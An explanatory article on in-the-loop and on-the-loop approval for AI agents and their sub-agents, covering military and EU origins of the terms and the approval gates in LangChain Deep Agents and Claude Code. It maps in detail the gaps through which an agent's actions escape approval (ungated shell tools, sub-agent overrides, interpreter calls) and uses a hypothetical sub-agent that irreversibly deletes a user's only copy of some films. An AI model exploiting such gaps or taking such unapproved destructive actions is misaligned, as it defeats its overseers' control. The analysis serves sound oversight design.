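# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop approval for AI agents and their sub-agents

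## What in the loop and on the loop mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a cycle. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many agents can edit files and run programs on a user's computer, so a bad choice can do real damage. People supervise agents in two main ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the software carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the action does not happen in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

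The distinction between in the loop and on the loop is fairly easy to keep with one agent and one user. It gets harder when the agent starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of the job. Software that holds the first agent's actions for approval may not hold the sub-agent's, so a user can believe they are in the loop when they aren't being asked to approve the actions that matter.

### Where the terms come from

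Both phrases were used in the military before they were used in coding. The US Air Force predicted that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor "the execution of certain decisions". *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quoted this prediction as a warning and sorted robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input.

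The report called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", a term it also applied to on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. One real example of limited supervision is the C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, observed that its operator has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. Israel's Iron Dome is formally in the loop because it needs an operator's command before it fires, but the operator must give that command almost instantly or the interception fails. A shortage of time can therefore weaken human control under either arrangement.

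Two days after that report, the US Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, which defined the US military's own terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but its operator can step in and stop it. An autonomous weapon needs no further human input once someone has activated it. The main distinction is whether a person or the weapon selects the targets, so human-supervised weapons are classed as autonomous.

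The wording changed little in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), where "human-supervised" became "operator-supervised". Some of its details are more relevant to software agents than the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". It defines supervision as the ability to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a stop button that works too late does not count. Semi-autonomy does not require approval of every step. A homing missile that locks on after launch can qualify as semi-autonomous, since the operator has chosen the target and the missile only guides itself there. The operator can also approve a target group, but it must be specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than tanks in general.

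People have long disagreed about what the directive requires. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) said it made having a human "in the loop" a basic requirement for decisions to use lethal force. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official formerly in charge of the policy, replied that US policy contains no such requirement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, made the same point and added that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. The directive's text supports this reading. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it lets senior officials approve weapons that fall outside its default limits. It also allowed supervised weapons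 to choose their own targets, except people, when defending a base or a vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for a human in the loop, which means the department accepted a human on the loop in those cases.

Nor does the hardware settle which arrangement is in force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril, which can run a whole mission by itself and which the company has marketed as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator nonetheless makes the final call on whether to engage. The same machine could run either way, and the people who field it choose. (The definitions themselves may shift again: as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported, President Trump ordered the department to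 update the directive by early September 2026.)

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, published on 8 April 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, brought the terms into European policy and changed their meaning. In the loop meant that a person is *able* to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. On the loop meant that a person is able to intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. A third term, human-in-command, meant the ability to oversee the system's whole activity, including its effects on society, and to decide when to use it.

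*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) defines the terms as people who build coding agents now use them. A person in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs, and a person on the loop watches alerts or a dashboard and intervenes on exceptions. Unlike the 2019 definitions, these leave out the design stage and require the person in the loop to approve actions, not just be able to intervene. If an agent runs each command without waiting for approval but its user can press a stop key between any two steps, that user is arguably in the loop by the 2019 definition but on the loop by today's usage.

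The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, noted that the guidelines were not binding. The Commission also attached a condition to the choice between approaches: other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### What Article 14 asks for

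The EU's AI Act of 2024 introduced binding rules. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, meaning AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in certain regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the article's fourth paragraph, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar control.

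Nearly all of this describes a human on the loop. The power to disregard an output is a partial exception, because it gives a person something like prior control when the system only recommends. When the system acts, as an agent does, the output is already an action, which a person can only stop or undo.

Only the fifth paragraph requires prior confirmation. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Users of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is considered disproportionate.

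*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) objects that Article 14 considers human-in-the-loop only partially and ignores how much set-ups can vary, from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the end, to involved interaction. The objection seems right for agents, because the fourth paragraph of Article 14 does not distinguish a product that offers only monitoring and a stop button from one that also holds every deletion for approval.

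Under the Act as adopted, Article 14 applies to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 14 already binds a given system at the end of 2026 depends on whether the postponement is adopted. An agent that tidies files on a developer's laptop would not ordinarily be high-risk in any case, so for most of the tools discussed here, the vendor and the user decide the approval arrangement.

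### How an agent acts on a computer

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, break the agent's cycle into four steps. The program around the model, which they call the harness, carries them out:

1. It sends the model the task and the record of everything so far.
2. It searches the model's response for tool calls and for a sign that the task is finished.
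3. If there are tool calls, it may ask the user for permission before running the sensitive ones.
4. If the task is not finished, it adds the response and the results of the tool calls to the record and starts again.

A tool call is a structured request, containing a tool's name and parameters, for the software to do something such as edit a file. Approval is possible because the model produces only text, and nothing on the computer changes until the harness acts on that text. An approval gate is software that holds a tool call until a person, a rule or another model allows it. The gate can sit in middleware, which is code between the model's request and its execution. All human-in-the-loop approval happens at step three, which Robbes and colleagues describe as optional.

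They also describe how users typically choose which actions need approval. Users can set each tool to be always allowed, approved case by case, or forbidden. For example, a user might let the agent read files freely, require approval before it writes them, and bar it from the internet. A permission mode bundles such choices into one setting, so the same agent, like the Altius, can run in the loop at one time and on the loop at another. Some agents also support a basic form of on-the-loop supervision, in which the user can interrupt, add guidance and let the work resume.

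Permissions by tool work well when each tool does one kind of thing. A tool that reads files cannot delete them, so its name tells a user most of what they need to know. But a shell command, which is a text instruction to the operating system, can read, change or delete anything the user's account can access. Some agents have little more than a shell, because they can use it to search, compile, test and manage versions of their code. On Linux or a Mac, `du -sh *` lists how much space each item in a folder takes up. `rm -r old-renders` deletes the folder `old-renders` and everything in it, normally without moving it to the trash. In the harness, both are calls to the same tool, with different text in the same parameter.

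None of the three settings handles that well. If the user always allows the shell, the deletion runs without approval, just like the listing. If the user forbids it, the agent can do very little. If the agent asks every time, the user gets many requests about harmless listings and risks approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must answer many similar requests. A finer gate has to check the command itself, which does not always reveal its effect. For example, `./cleanup.sh` runs whatever instructions the file contains, so a user who sees only the command cannot tell a listing from a deletion.

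A main agent typically starts a sub-agent through an ordinary tool call, whose main parameter is a task description in plain language. The sub-agent then goes through the same four steps on its own, usually with its own set of tools and a separate context (the text its model can see), and returns a result at the end. Because the sub-agent has its own step three, the developers must either put a gate there as well or route its calls through the main agent's gate.

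### One deletion, followed through each arrangement

Suppose a user's disk is nearly full, and the user tells an agent to free some space. The main agent starts a sub-agent with the task "find large folders that are no longer needed and remove them". The sub-agent lists the folders by size and finds that `old-renders` takes up 80 gigabytes and that nobody has opened it for a year. It then issues the command to delete the folder. The user knows that the folder holds the only copy of some finished films, but neither agent does.

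If every tool call by any agent needs approval, the user gets three requests, for the delegation, the listing and the deletion. The deletion request shows the folder's name, so a user who reads it can refuse and keep the films. This is human-in-the-loop approval in the full sense. Its weakness is that the user may not read the third request after approving two dull ones.

If the gate covers only the main agent's calls, the user gets one request, to start a sub-agent that will remove large folders no longer needed. The user asked for this and has no good reason to refuse. The sub-agent then runs the listing and the deletion without asking. Although the user approved starting the sub-agent, no person was in the loop for the deletion, the one action that could not be undone.

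On the loop, the user gets no requests and watches the work on a screen. The deletion may take only a second or two, and interrupting it halfway saves only part of the folder, so the user is in much the same position as the C-RAM operator with half a second to veto. Monitoring works better against harm that builds up slowly, such as an agent spending an hour rewriting the wrong program, because the user has time to notice and can still prevent some of the damage. The Pentagon's test is whether a person can stop the system before it does unacceptable damage. By that test, the user supervises the rewriting but does not really supervise the deletion, even though the stop key is the same.

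Approving the delegation is not the same as approving the command, mainly because the command did not yet exist. The sub-agent chose `old-renders` after reading a list that the user had not seen when the request came up. The user approved a purpose, and many commands fit that purpose, some of them disastrous. An approval settles less as more happens between it and the act. Just Security raises a close parallel in its discussion of target groups. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the original approval still covers the search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

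An approval gate is there to catch the agent's mistakes, and a person who approves only the delegation to a sub-agent cannot catch mistakes that have yet to be made. A manager who tells an employee to clear out a storeroom does not expect a phone call about each box, and an agent that asked about each folder would hardly be worth having. This comparison may be right about who bears responsibility, but it assumes that the sub-agent knows what the employee would know, for example that finished films are not rubbish. A task description for a sub-agent is a kind of plan, and Macedo, drawing on an earlier experiment with agents that plan first and act afterwards, warns that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily and concludes that the human checkpoint belongs on the irreversible step.

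A narrower delegation helps because the user can judge it in advance. "Delete only what is in the browser's cache folder" is closer to targeting a particular formation of tanks than to targeting tanks in general. But the model may not follow that instruction, so something else has to enforce it.

### Approval, sandbox and log

A sandbox is a technical boundary that enforces limits on which files, programs and networks a command can reach, whoever approved the command. If the sandbox lets the sub-agent write only to the cache folder, an attempt to delete `old-renders` fails, even if the user carelessly clicked yes. But a sandbox doesn't check whether an action is wise, so if `old-renders` is inside the permitted area, the sub-agent can still delete the films. Robbes and colleagues argue that running an agent in a container, a common kind of sandbox, makes full autonomy less risky because it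 controls what the agent can affect.

Approval and sandboxing are separate controls, though people often confuse them, perhaps because vendors offer both as safety settings. With approval, someone judges at the time whether an action should go ahead. A sandbox limits in advance what the agent can do, whether or not anyone is watching. Either can be used without the other. A sub-agent might ask the user to approve every command while running outside the sandbox that confines its parent, or it might run inside a tight sandbox and never ask for approval.

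A log provides weaker oversight than having a human in or on the loop. Someone who reads it afterwards can learn that a sub-agent deleted `old-renders` at 14:02, and perhaps which agent gave it the task. This helps them find the fault and restore a backup if there is one, but it doesn't put them on the loop, which requires a chance to intervene while intervention still helps. A live display that nobody is watching is also just a log. So "a human reviews the agent's activity" describes supervision only if the human looks in time to intervene.

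### Where published loops ask for a person

Macedo provides a little evidence on how often people ask for approval when they have agents work on their own. The paper studies loop specifications, which are written instructions that give an agent a goal, a way to check its own work and a rule for stopping, so that nobody has to prompt it at every step. "Loop" here means the agent's repeated work, which may or may not include a person. Macedo read all fifty specifications in one public catalogue, the Loop Library, and coded their features by hand.

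Eighteen of the fifty (36%) included human approval, concentrated on actions that were destructive, affected live systems, involved money or reached the outside world. Deleting `old-renders` is destructive, so an author who followed this pattern would have required approval for it. These authors mostly used people to approve particular steps rather than to check results. Only one of the fifty relied mainly on a person to check that the work was done, while 35 relied mainly on automatic tests or fixed rules.

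The 36% figure supports only limited conclusions because it comes from one catalogue, which one person coded and which Macedo notes is not a random sample. Macedo also did not run the specifications, so the figure covers cases where an author wrote that a person should approve something. It does not measure whether the software then held the action or whether anyone read the request. The catalogue contains little about sub-agents. Of the fifty loops, 39 use a single agent, nine split the work between a maker and a checker, and only two have one agent directing helpers.

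## LangChain Deep Agents: middleware that pauses a tool call

An instruction that a person should approve deletions has no effect unless software holds each deletion until the person answers. The documentation for Deep Agents, LangChain's open-source framework, describes such a mechanism in detail. According to LangChain's *create_deep_agent*, an agent built with the framework starts with tools for reading, writing and searching files, a tool named `execute` that runs shell commands, and a tool named `task` that starts sub-agents. The `execute` tool works only if the developer has attached a backend (the environment that holds the agent's files) that can run commands.

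Developers choose which tools need approval through the `interrupt_on` setting, which pairs tool names with rules. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, `True` pauses every call to a tool and `False` lets every call run. Developers can also write custom rules. Without this setting, Deep Agents normally omits the approval middleware, so tool calls run without waiting for approval.

### From the proposed call to the resumed run

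The middleware acts after the model has responded and before any tool runs, which is step three of the cycle that Robbes and colleagues describe. In the default mode, LangChain gives roughly this sequence:

1. The model produces a response that contains one or more tool calls.
2. The middleware compares the name of each tool with the `interrupt_on` list.
3. If any call needs approval, the middleware builds a request containing the tool's name, its arguments and the permitted answers. It then raises an interrupt, which stops the run.
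4. A component known as a checkpointer saves the state of the run.
5. The developer's program shows the request to a person and collects a decision.
6. The program resumes the run with that decision. Approved calls go ahead, and the model gets a message in place of a result for the others.

The checkpointer is required because the paused run has to stay saved until a person answers, which may take minutes or days. The program has to pass the same thread ID when it resumes so that the checkpointer loads the right run. LangChain's examples keep the state in the program's memory, which is fine for testing, but a restart loses the paused run. For real use, LangChain recommends a database.

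Step five happens outside the framework. Deep Agents hands over the request and accepts whatever decision comes back, but it cannot verify that a person made it. One of LangChain's examples prints each pending action and then approves all of them with a single line of code, presumably to keep the example short. If a developer copied that line into a product, the agent would still pause each time, but no person would review the action.

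The model can propose several calls that need approval at once. By default, the middleware puts them into one request, and the program must return its decisions in the same order. If the program mixes up the order, an approval meant for a listing could let a deletion run. LangChain now recommends a newer mode in which each call has its own request and ID, and plans to make it the default. In this mode, if a program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools behind the valid answers may run while their requests still look unanswered. Answering again runs those tools a second time, which could mean paying an invoice twice.

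### Approve, edit, reject, respond

| Decision | What happens to the call | What the model receives |
| - | - | - |
| Approve | It runs as proposed | The tool's result |
| Edit | It runs with the reviewer's changes | The result, with a note that a reviewer replaced the call |
| Reject | It does not run | The reviewer's message, or a default one telling the model that the tool did not run and not to retry the same call unless the user asks |
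| Respond | It does not run | The reviewer's words, as if the tool had returned them |

"Respond" is for tools that exist only to ask the user a question. The person answers in place of the tool, so their reply becomes its result. LangChain warns developers not to use it to refuse an action, because the model may treat the message as a sign that the action succeeded.

Suppose the sub-agent from the disk-space example proposes `rm -r old-renders`, and the user picks "respond" and types "leave the films alone". The folder survives, but the record makes it look as if the command ran and returned the user's message as its output. The model may then tell the user that it has freed 80 gigabytes and start a job that needs the space. If the user picks "reject" instead, the record shows that the command never ran.

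Setting a tool to `True` in the Python version offers all four decisions, so a developer who gates the shell this way also gives users the wrong way to say no. Listing the permitted decisions for `execute` explicitly removes it. (In the LangChain page for JavaScript, the default is only approve, edit and reject.)

With "edit", the reviewer can rewrite a shell command before it runs, for example to delete a cache folder instead of `old-renders`. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times. A rejection stops only one call, so the model can still pursue the same end another way. The user gets another request if the model tries a different shell command, but not if it uses a tool that the developer left off the list.

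A developer can make "approve" the only decision available to the reviewer, which LangChain's example labels "Must approve (no rejection allowed)". The reviewer can then refuse only by leaving the run paused.

### What gets past the list

The gate looks up tools by name, and any tool missing from its list runs without approval. This matters most for the shell tool, `execute`. If `write_file` and `edit_file` are gated but `execute` is not, the agent can still overwrite or delete any file the backend lets it reach. Gating a special `delete_file` tool, as several of LangChain's examples do, leaves the same gap if `execute` is ungated.

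Deep Agents also has permission rules for particular file paths. A rule can allow an operation, deny it or pause it for approval, so a developer could require approval for any write to a folder of passwords. But these rules apply only to the built-in file tools, not to a shell command that writes to the same folder.

Putting `execute` on the list closes these gaps, but then every `ls` needs approval too. To reduce the number of requests, a developer can attach a `when` condition, a function that receives the proposed call and returns `True` to pause it or `False` to let it run. LangChain's example pauses a file write only if the path is outside the agent's workspace, which is easy to check because the path is a separate argument. A shell command is harder to check because it is a line of text that may contain several commands or, like `./cleanup.sh`, not show what it does. The safer design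 is therefore to let through a few exact commands known to be harmless and pause everything else. A condition that pauses only commands containing `rm` would miss every deletion written some other way.

According to LangChain's documentation, the middleware evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. If the result has changed to `False`, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. For example, a condition might require approval only during office hours, which end at 17:00. If the agent proposes a deletion at 16:58 and the user rejects it at 17:02, the deletion still goes ahead. In the default mode, the middleware raises an error if the result has changed for some of the pending calls but not others, which catches some of these cases. Developers can avoid the problem entirely by making the condition depend only on the call itself.

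### What a sub-agent inherits

Deep Agents offers three kinds of sub-agent, and they differ in whether the main agent's gate covers them. The rules in LangChain's reference are explicit:

- A declarative sub-agent, which the developer describes with a name, instructions and perhaps some tools, inherits the main agent's `interrupt_on` setting. If it has a setting of its own, that one overrides the inherited one.
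- A compiled sub-agent, which the developer builds separately and plugs in as a finished program, does not inherit the setting. The developer must build any approval into it.
- A remote sub-agent, which runs as a background task on another deployment, does not inherit the setting either. Its approval rules have to be set up where it runs.

The framework also adds a general-purpose sub-agent unless the developer disables or replaces it. LangChain builds it from the same middleware stack as declarative sub-agents, so it presumably inherits the gate the same way.

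The default is safe for a developer who writes only declarative sub-agents, since a sub-agent with no setting of its own is as restricted as its parent. Mistakes are likely when a developer overrides that default. LangChain's *Subagents* describes the override as "Subagent value overrides the default", which most naturally means that the new list replaces the whole old one. LangChain's sample code fits this reading, since it adds approval for file reads in a sub-agent and repeats the approval for deletions that the main agent already had. A developer who wrote only the new line, meaning to make the sub-agent stricter, would probably remove all the other approvals it would have inherited.

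Compiled sub-agents have no `interrupt_on` field, so the main agent's configuration doesn't show whether they pause for approval. A team might test an agent in a sandbox without approval, then add it to a main agent whose settings require approval for every command. Those settings would not apply to the sub-agent, so it would still run commands without approval.

When a sub-agent's call pauses, the interrupt appears in the parent's run and the program handles it like one from the main agent, so the user doesn't have to watch each sub-agent separately. By default, the program receives the request without the sub-agent's running output, which the developer has to turn on. In LangChain's examples, the request shows the tool, its arguments and the permitted decisions, but not the name of the agent that made the call. LangChain puts that name in the run's metadata, along with the ID of the `task`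 call that started the sub-agent, so a developer can trace a tool call back to the delegation that led to it.

A person who sees only `rm -r old-renders` has less to go on than one who has followed the work, but may still know something that the sub-agent does not. A sub-agent normally sees only its task description. If the user told the main agent an hour earlier that `old-renders` holds finished films, the sub-agent has no access to that unless the main agent passed it on. (An experimental "fork" mode gives the sub-agent the parent's conversation as well.)

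Declarative sub-agents cannot start their own sub-agents through `task`, because only the main agent has that tool. This limits delegation to one step and makes the inheritance rules fairly easy to check.

A developer can also put the pause inside a tool. LangChain's example gives a sub-agent a `request_approval` tool, which stops the run and asks a person to approve an action that the model describes. This is much weaker than the middleware because the model has to choose to call the tool, and the sample code includes a message for the case where it doesn't. An approval also only returns text saying that the action may proceed, and nothing connects it to the command that the agent runs afterwards.

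### The disk-space example as a configuration

The following code sets up the earlier example with a gate on the shell:

```python
agent = create_deep_agent(
    model=model,
    backend=backend,  # one that can run shell commands
    interrupt_on={
        "execute": {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"]},
    },
    subagents=[{
        "name": "disk-cleaner",
        "description": "Finds and removes large unused folders",
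        "system_prompt": "Free disk space and report what you removed.",
    }],
    checkpointer=MemorySaver(),
)
```

The user asks for more free space, and the main agent calls `task` to start `disk-cleaner`. `task` is not on the list of tools that need approval, so the sub-agent starts without a request. The sub-agent has no approval setting of its own, so it inherits the main agent's gate on `execute`. Its first command, `du -sh *`, pauses, and the user approves it. Its next command, `rm -r old-renders`, also pauses. The user rejects it with the message "These are finished films. Do not delete them. Suggest other folders." The command does not run, and the sub-agent receives the message.

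Small changes to this configuration produce very different results under the documented rules:

| Change | Requests the user gets | Does the deletion pause? |
| - | - | - |
| None | Listing, deletion | Yes |
| The main list contains only `task` | Delegation | No |
| The sub-agent has its own list, containing only `write_file` | None | No, if its list replaces the inherited one |
| `disk-cleaner` is a compiled sub-agent with no gate inside | None | No |

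If only `task` is gated, the user approves the sub-agent's purpose but never sees the command it runs. The sub-agent inherits the list of gated tools, but the list contains only `task`, which the sub-agent doesn't have. Gating both `task` and `execute` would show the user all three requests.

### Calls that the agent makes from code

In May 2026 LangChain added a feature that lets an agent write a short program instead of issuing its tool calls one at a time (Lovell, 2026, *Give Your Agents an Interpreter*). The agent sends JavaScript to a tool named `eval`, and the program can loop over many items, call tools and return only the final result. The feature is still in beta.

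Tool calls from inside such a program bypass the normal path, and LangChain's *Interpreters* warns that the framework does not enforce `interrupt_on` for each of them. Agents are not exposed by default, because the developer has to turn on this kind of tool calling and name the permitted tools. But if the developer permits `execute`, the agent can run shell commands without requesting approval for each one, even if `execute` is on the `interrupt_on` list. The default limit is 256 tool calls per program.

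Starting sub-agents from code, by contrast, is on by default for any agent that has both sub-agents and this feature. LangChain's *Use interpreters to dispatch and orchestrate Deep Agents subagents from code* compares it to calling tools from code, which suggests that a gate on `task` would not pause these delegations either. Developers can switch this off so that all delegation goes through the ordinary `task` tool.

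Since `eval` is a tool, a developer could put it on the list and have a person approve each program before it runs. But a program that lists folders and deletes the largest does not contain the name `old-renders`, so the reviewer could not tell from the program which folder it would delete, much as when approving the delegation.

### The ready-made terminal agent

LangChain also publishes `dcode`, a finished coding agent for the terminal built on Deep Agents. According to its LangChain reference page, approval applies to tool calls that the model requests, but `dcode` reads files from the project folder before it shows any approval prompt, and those files can affect what it does next. LangChain therefore tells users not to run it in a folder they don't trust without a sandbox, and refers them to a separate threat model for details. Approval is the wrong control for this risk because a hostile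 file may already have influenced the model before the first approval request appears.

In a non-interactive run, no user is present to respond, so pausing would leave the agent stuck. For these runs, LangChain provides middleware that checks each shell command against a list of allowed commands and returns an error to the model if the command is not on the list. This is consistent with LangChain's general "trust the LLM" security model, in which the agent can do anything its tools allow. LangChain tells developers to set limits in the tools or the sandbox instead of relying on the model to restrain itself.

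### How other frameworks compare

Other frameworks share the basic pattern of pausing, saving and resuming, but their defaults differ. In Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, once the developer adds the handler, every tool needs approval except those on an allowed list. If the developer forgets to list a tool, the user gets an unnecessary request, whereas in Deep Agents the tool runs without approval. Strands Agents also has an optional trust mode, in which a user can approve a call and skip all later requests for the same tool in that session. A user who trusted a shell tool after a harmless `du` would also have approved a later `rm`, unless the developer had set the tool to always require approval. Vstorm's *human in the loop*, an example for a similar Python framework, uses the same `interrupt_on` list with `execute` on it, and its sample program also approves requests automatically. Sagents,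 a framework for the programming language Elixir, passes a sub-agent's pause up to the parent as Deep Agents does, and its sample request shows the user which sub-agent needs approval and for which tool.

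## Claude Code: how a sub-agent's shell command reaches the user

Deep Agents makes the developer list the tools that need approval, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal and code editors, has a built-in approval gate and lets the user choose how strict it is. Its shell tool is `Bash`, and its main agent starts sub-agents through a tool named `Agent`. Anthropic releases new versions several times a week and changed the rules for sub-agents repeatedly during 2026, so their behavior often depends on the version.

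### Six permission modes

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which differ in what runs without a request for approval. The last column of the table shows how each mode handles the command `rm -r old-renders` if the folder is inside the working directory (where the user started Claude Code) and the user has added no rules.

| Mode | What runs without a request | What happens to the deletion |
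| - | - | - |
| Manual (`default` in settings) | Reads | It waits for the user |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands in the working directory | It runs |
| `plan` | Reads, and commands that the classifier approves | The classifier decides, or the user if auto mode is unavailable |
| `auto` | Whatever the classifier lets through | The classifier decides |
| `dontAsk` | Reads and actions that the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
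| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | It runs |

In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code have normally started in this mode since version 2.1.283. A user who keeps this default is therefore on the loop for most shell commands and has to choose Manual mode to be in the loop.

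`acceptEdits` is riskier than its name suggests, because it also approves file commands, including `rm`. Anthropic recommends the mode to people who prefer to review changes afterwards, in an editor or with version control. That works for edited code, but if `rm` deletes films that were never under version control, there is nothing left to review.

A few actions trigger an approval request or a refusal in every mode, including an `rm` command aimed at a critical path, such as the user's home folder or the whole disk. Even in `bypassPermissions` mode, the terminal shows a request with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. Users can switch this protection off. The check does not protect `old-renders` because it is an ordinary folder.

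### Which mode a sub-agent runs in

Users define a sub-agent in a text file with a name, a description and instructions, and they can set a permission mode there too. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent without such a setting inherits the main conversation's mode. If it has one, the main conversation's mode determines whether the setting counts:

| Main conversation | What happens to the sub-agent's own setting |
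| - | - |
| `acceptEdits`, `auto` or `bypassPermissions` | Claude Code ignores it and runs the sub-agent in the main conversation's mode |
| `plan` | The sub-agent stays in plan mode. With `dontAsk`, Claude Code also refuses anything it would otherwise ask about |
| Manual or `dontAsk` | It applies, unless it is `bypassPermissions`, or `auto` where auto mode is unavailable |

The first row means that a user can't rely on a mode to keep one sub-agent strict. Suppose a team sets `disk-cleaner` to Manual so that it always asks before deleting. This works while the main conversation is in Manual mode too. If the user switches the conversation to `acceptEdits` to save time on code edits, the sub-agent follows and can delete folders without asking. An ask rule, which makes Claude Code request approval for matching commands, is a better tool for this because it holds whichever mode is on. (In `dontAsk`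 mode, Claude Code refuses the matching command instead.)

The last row allows the opposite mismatch. If the main conversation is in Manual mode but the file for `disk-cleaner` sets `acceptEdits`, the sub-agent can delete `old-renders` without asking the user, even though Manual mode is supposed to require approval. Teams often keep these files in a shared project folder, so a colleague may have chosen that setting. Claude Code ignores the setting in sub-agents that come with plugins, for what Anthropic calls security reasons, but applies it in a project's own files.

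The exception is `bypassPermissions`, which a sub-agent can use to skip requests only when the main conversation also uses it. Anthropic does not say why, but the restriction is probably there to stop a sub-agent from getting around two steps required of the user. The user has to enable the mode when starting the session and, the first time, accept a warning about responsibility for whatever the agent does. Anthropic added this exception in version 2.1.267, which implies that a sub-agent's file could previously switch off requests while the user was still in Manual mode.

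### How the request gets to the user

A foreground sub-agent blocks the main conversation until it finishes, and its requests go directly to the user. A background sub-agent works while the user and the main agent do other things. Background work became the default in interactive sessions with version 2.1.232, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.230 to v2.1.232 Major Updates* (2026).

In Manual mode, the disk-space example would go roughly like this:

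1. The main agent calls `Agent` with a task description. Manual mode asks about most file edits, shell commands and network access. Starting a sub-agent is none of these, so the user presumably gets no request.
2. `disk-cleaner` starts in the background. It sees the task description and the project's standing instructions, but not the conversation in which the user mentioned the films.
3. It proposes `du -sh *`. Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands that includes `du`, so the listing should run at once.
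4. It proposes `rm -r old-renders`. Claude Code runs any hooks (pieces of the user's own code that run at fixed moments, here just before a tool call), checks the user's rules and finds that the command needs approval.
5. The request appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name. The sub-agent waits for an answer, while the main conversation continues.
6. The user approves the command or presses Esc to refuse it.

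The Deep Agents configuration produced two approval requests for the same work, including one for the harmless listing. In Claude Code, the user sees only the request for the deletion. The sub-agent's name also helps the user tell which task the command belongs to when several sub-agents are running.

When the user refuses a sub-agent's command, the sub-agent keeps running and can propose deleting another folder. But if the user refuses a command from the main agent without adding a comment, Claude Code ends the turn and waits for new instructions. Sub-agents also lack the main agent's tool for asking the user questions. If `disk-cleaner` is unsure whether anyone needs `old-renders`, it can propose the deletion and let the user object, or finish and mention its doubt in its report. Users can intervene earlier by opening a running sub-agent's transcript and writing to the sub-agent.

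A fork inherits the whole conversation, as in Deep Agents, so its context would have included the user's remark about the films. That makes the mistake less likely but does not change who has to approve the command.

### Answers that last beyond one call

Anthropic's example is a request to run a project's tests with `npm test`. The user can choose "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that start with `npm test`, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", or "No". The two middle answers also affect later commands.

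For a shell command, "don't ask again" normally saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same repository. Approval for editing files lasts until the session ends. If the request came from a background sub-agent, Claude Code applies any lasting answer to every agent in the session, including the main conversation and sub-agents that have not started yet.

A lasting approval that covers all the agents is harmless enough for `npm test` in a familiar project, but riskier for a command whose effect depends on who runs it and when. A script that deletes temporary files may be safe after the tests have finished and destructive while another sub-agent is still using those files. Claude Code offers lasting approval only when the request can show everything that the approval would allow, so the user can read which commands the rule covers but has to remember that it applies to every agent.

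Choosing auto mode approves the command and also switches the session to auto mode, which its sub-agents must then use too. A user who chooses it in response to one sub-agent's request presumably moves from in the loop to on the loop for all of them.

### How many requests one person can face

Sub-agents have been able to start their own sub-agents since version 2.1.172, which Anthropic (2026) released in June. The 21 July release, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) summarises, added settings for how deeply sub-agents can nest and how many can run at once. By default, sub-agents can now nest three layers below the main conversation, and 20 can run at once. If the model tries to start another, the attempt fails with an error that includes an instruction not to retry. Anthropic does not limit the total number per session.

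If all 20 sub-agents work directly under the main agent, 21 agents can each have a command waiting for the same person. Nesting usually lowers this number because a sub-agent normally waits for the ones it has started. If the main agent starts two sub-agents, each of these starts two, and each of those starts two more, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sub-agents, but only the eight in the bottom layer are issuing commands. If every agent started three instead, there would be 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sub-agents, too many to run at once.

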